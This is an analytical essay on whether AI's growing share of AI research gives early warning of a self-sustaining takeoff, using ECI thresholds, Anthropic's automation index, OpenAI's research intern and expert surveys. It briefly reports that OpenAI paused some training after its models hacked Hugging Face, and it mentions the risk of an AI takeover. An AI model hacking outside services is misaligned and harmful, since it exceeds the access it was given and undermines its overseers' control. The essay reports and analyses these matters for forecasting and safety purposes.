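The best reply to the argument for a short window is that AI will presumably be able to do half of AI research before it can do all of it. If the other half takes years to automate, progress should speed up noticeably long before full automation, while people can still follow most of the work. People might then have years to respond, even if the final stage were fast.

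### Would a weaker version come first?

Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 blog post. He predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it doubled within a single year. Doubling now takes more than 20 years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards.

Christiano's main reason was that people usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one, and use the poor version if it is useful at all. AI that is mediocre at AI research should therefore come before AI that is excellent at it, and should already speed research up somewhat. He also didn't expect a large jump when people left the process, because by then they would add little to what AI could do alone.

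In a written debate with Christiano in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed that steadily improving abilities must have steadily growing effects. He argued that human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar structure, but nobody watching chimpanzees would have predicted a Moon landing. He also expected regulation and slow institutions to limit AI's effect on economic growth, so the economy could look normal almost to the end. Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees in his post, arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies work hard on any useful ability.

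Yudkowsky's older comparison with a nuclear pile suggests how both could be partly right. When each fission triggers 0.5 more on average, one fission leads to a chain of two on average, including itself. At 0.9 the average chain is ten, and at 0.99 it is 100. Enrico Fermi's team tracked this increase while building the first reactor in Chicago in 1942. They predicted which layer of the pile would make the reaction self-sustaining, while people in the street outside noticed nothing.

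If AI research behaves similarly, the window to act opens much earlier for people who can see the measurements than for everyone else. On Christiano's view, the first evidence worth acting on is a moderate, lasting speed-up while people still do much of the research, whereas Yudkowsky's view implies that the public may never get a clear sign.

Even if the acceleration starts gradually, there may not be much time left, because part of the gradual phase may already be over. Christiano himself now sees a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Gradual automation would also give companies time to shorten their training runs, so retraining would slow the final stage less.

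### A threshold of 15%

The nearest equivalent to Fermi's measurement is a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues of whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues consider such self-sustaining acceleration necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

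returns to research × research effort gained per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

Research effort here includes people, AI labour and the computing power for experiments. The 6.5 comes from data on past models, whose scores rose by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does, so tripling the efficiency of training is worth about seven points. They put the returns to research at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. This leaves

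research effort gained per ECI point > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%

A company needs algorithms about 15% better to gain one more point from software alone. With returns of 1, ideas become proportionally harder to find, so keeping up the pace then takes 15% more research effort. If the improved model supplies more than that, progress speeds up without new staff or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

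Nobody has published that comparison, so Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code. Studies at the time had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. In 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the documentation of Claude Mythos Preview said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive to meet the condition over the whole period.

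The loop speeds up progress even below the threshold. If the numbers of people and chips keep growing steadily, the same equations imply that algorithms eventually improve 1/(1 − k) times as fast as they would without feedback, where k is the gain per point multiplied by 6.5. The same formula gives the length of the chains in a nuclear pile.

| Research effort gained per ECI point | Eventual pace, compared with no feedback |
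|---|---|
| 3% | 1.2 times |
| 9% | 2.4 times |
| 12% | 4.5 times |
| 14% | 11 times |
| Just over 15% | no steady pace, because progress keeps accelerating |

Whether this gives useful warning depends on how quickly the gain per point rises. If it rose from 9% to 15% over several years, progress would become many times faster before the company reached the threshold. But the pace takes time to adjust, so if two new models raised the gain from 9% to 15% within six months, the company might cross the threshold while progress was still only two or three times as fast as it would be without feedback.

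Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Chan and colleagues write that newer systems are "likely approaching" the threshold, but they cite this same calculation, so their statement is not separate evidence.

### How far can anyone trust the 9%?

The comparison between 9% and 15% could easily come out differently. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone:

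| Change | Threshold | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year, not threefold | 23% | 9% |
| Staff are twice as productive with AI, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Staff are four times as productive, but labour is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

The tenfold figure is a recent estimate for all AI software, including post-training. It would put Anthropic past the threshold already, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of the calculation. Algorithms improving tenfold a year would add about 15 ECI points annually by themselves. The best score has been rising by about that much in total, and some of that rise must have come from larger training runs.

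Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, because companies would be getting less progress for each unit of effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders can't tell how much this adds to total research effort, because companies don't publish how they split their spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

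The fourfold productivity gain is the weakest input because it comes from staff estimating their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and cite a METR survey of technical workers whose answers ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. They also pair a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

Salaries have made up only about a third of the cost of developing models, according to another estimate they cite, so making people four times as productive increases total research effort by much less than fourfold.

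The most plausible corrections therefore lower the estimate, and Anthropic was probably below the threshold in mid-2026. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the recent rate could be higher. Suppose productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first 12 points and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four points would be over 20% per point, well above the threshold.

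ECI scores are also too imprecise to settle this by comparing one model with the next. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a one-point difference between two versions of Claude could easily be noise.

### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

Companies can see more of their own research than outsiders can. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

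Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated its level of automation. Anthropic says other companies could produce the same index and have outsiders validate it (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

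The rise from 1% to 26% in half a year doesn't mean that Claude contributes 26 times as much, because many tasks may have been just below AL4 in February and needed only a slightly better model to reach it. Claude is also rating its own work, and might be wrong about how closely people were involved.

The share of work that AI does is also a poor measure of its effect because AI changes what work a company does, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Redwood Research's blog. If agents run a thousand small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, their share of the work rises even if they discover nothing.

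Even if all the tasks were equally valuable, the index wouldn't measure how much faster research had become. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

The index is more useful for following the trend. If the share follows an ordinary S-shaped curve through the February and August figures, it will pass 90% in early 2027. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and people would still be supervising the work. But if the share rose from half to nearly all of the research in a few months, there would be much less time to act than Christiano's argument seems to imply.

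### Has this made research faster?

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). One reason for the difference is that AI makes it easy to produce low-value code. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

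Inferring the pace of AI progress from staff productivity is even harder. After the Mythos survey, Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help its staff about ten times as much to double the overall pace, a roughly 40-fold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a gain of about fivefold would be enough, if it amounts to everyone working five times as fast.

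If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress about 1.3-fold by Anthropic's estimate and about 1.8-fold by Redwood's. The same survey answer could therefore correspond to a minor boost or almost a doubling. Redwood doubts that the staff had really become four times as productive, but writes in its post's title that if they had, "I would radically shorten my timelines".

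METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is consistent with the August report. METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's earlier pace, so the estimate includes gains from more chips, more staff and people's new ideas. The August statement was only about AI's contribution. Still, an almost twofold speed-up is what we would expect early on if Christiano's argument is right.

### OpenAI's research intern

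In *Research acceleration*, a post from 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it now had an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set OpenAI's research priorities.

The announcement met the schedule Sam Altman gave in October 2025, when he named September 2026 as the target for an automated research intern and March 2028 as the target for a full automated researcher. It is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, because OpenAI chose the definition, did the measuring and had a reason to meet its deadline. Chan and colleagues also point out that even GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

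The next target may be realistic. A three-day task takes about 24 working hours and a three-month project about 500, which is between four and five doublings. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every three to four months, AI would reach three-month projects in 13 to 18 months. Chan and colleagues similarly mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. But a system that completes a three-month project half the time may still need a lot of help from people.

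The companies' own safety measures could make the pace of progress harder to interpret. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's September post mentioned pausing some training after the company's models hacked Hugging Face. A pause slows progress without making the AI worse at research. Someone watching only the pace might conclude that the danger had receded, then see a sudden jump when training resumed.

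### What the public trend shows

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score started to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's measure of task length accelerated by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' greater use of reinforcement learning. AI systems were doing little AI research at the time, so the pace of progress can nearly double when people find a better method, without any feedback loop.

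Since then the public index has risen steadily, by about 15 points a year. It rose at nearly the same rate, about 16 points a year, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The writer Ramez Naam, who published a post titled *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

Naam's reading is a good argument against the claim that runaway progress has already begun, but a weaker one against the claim that AI is helping. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be supplying part of the extra effort needed to keep progress from slowing. The public index also leaves out unreleased models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so people need evidence from inside the companies.

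Evidence from inside an AI company can be ambiguous too. Anthropic calculated its own version of the ECI, and Mythos Preview's score in April 2026 was far above the earlier trend. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the size of the acceleration depends on where the old trend ends. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the old trend ends at Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 if it ends at Opus 4.6, the next flagship model. The same few scores can therefore show progress speeding up less than twofold or more than fourfold.

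The post also gives reasons to think the jump was partly temporary or exaggerated. Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new class of larger models, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that later models might return to a slower pace once computing power is back on its usual trend. Anthropic may also concentrate on the benchmarks it uses internally. Naam adjusted the scores to match public ones and got a smaller jump, although his graph may contain errors. However, METR's November study makes a one-off jump less likely.

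### What AI researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, of whom 11 worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. Seventeen described a gradual progression from AI that helps with programming to AI that does research by itself. They disagreed about what happens after that. Most of the current company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would first require a fundamental breakthrough.

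Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 also doubted for technical reasons that growth would become explosive, most often citing limits on computing power. Only two dismissed the idea of AI recursively improving itself. One company researcher objected to treating self-improvement as something that will suddenly start working, and said it seemed "much more gradual".

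Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find having the ideas harder. This matters for early warning because AI could take over most of the visible work, such as writing code and running experiments, without speeding up progress very much. If AI's judgement about ideas later improved, that bottleneck might disappear quickly.

The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed, many of whom were recruited through personal contacts or because they had published on self-improving AI. One person grouped the answers into themes, and Claude helped classify them. The paper's summary also reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep their most advanced research systems for internal use or for governments, but the main text reports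 that half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such systems internal.

The interviews are also over a year old. One company researcher suggested watching for AI that could handle 40-hour tasks, and thought this might take five more doublings at about four months each, putting it in spring 2027. By March 2026, METR had measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so AI was at least keeping up with that schedule.

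In a METR survey from August 2025, the typical expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective training compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the typical superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave an 8% chance. A 1.9-fold speed-up at one company within a year or so would be a reason to raise those estimates, although the survey asked about a different event.

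### Has the warning already arrived?

The acceleration has probably begun, at least for the purpose of deciding when to start preparing. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic, OpenAI's intern and METR's estimate are all evidence of it, and METR's estimate doesn't depend on what a company's staff think of their own productivity. Drafting laws and requiring companies to report the pace of their research would do little harm if the acceleration later faded. If the window opened when Anthropic's progress measurably sped up in October 2025, more than a year of it has already passed.

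The case for stopping AI development is much weaker if it rests on the claim that progress has already become self-sustaining. The only published comparison of the feedback loop with the threshold for self-sustaining progress puts the loop below it, using numbers that could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The speed-up so far could be a one-time gain from handing routine work to AI, in which case it would level off as the 2024 acceleration did.

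People can therefore accept the same figures and still disagree about whether they have been warned. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff will see the figures as a familiar early stage. Someone who expects a sharp threshold may regard a twofold speed-up as the last sign they will get, and a sceptic can point to 2024. It is also hard to agree on a clearer sign in advance. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the more precisely a warning line is defined, the less it has to do with the danger. Another predicted that people would reach a near-term threshold and find it "not that big of a deal".

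A company could narrow the disagreement by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and the previous model to others, then comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues want such trials because they have almost no direct evidence of how much research effort each ECI point adds. With that number, one could tell how close a company is to the threshold.
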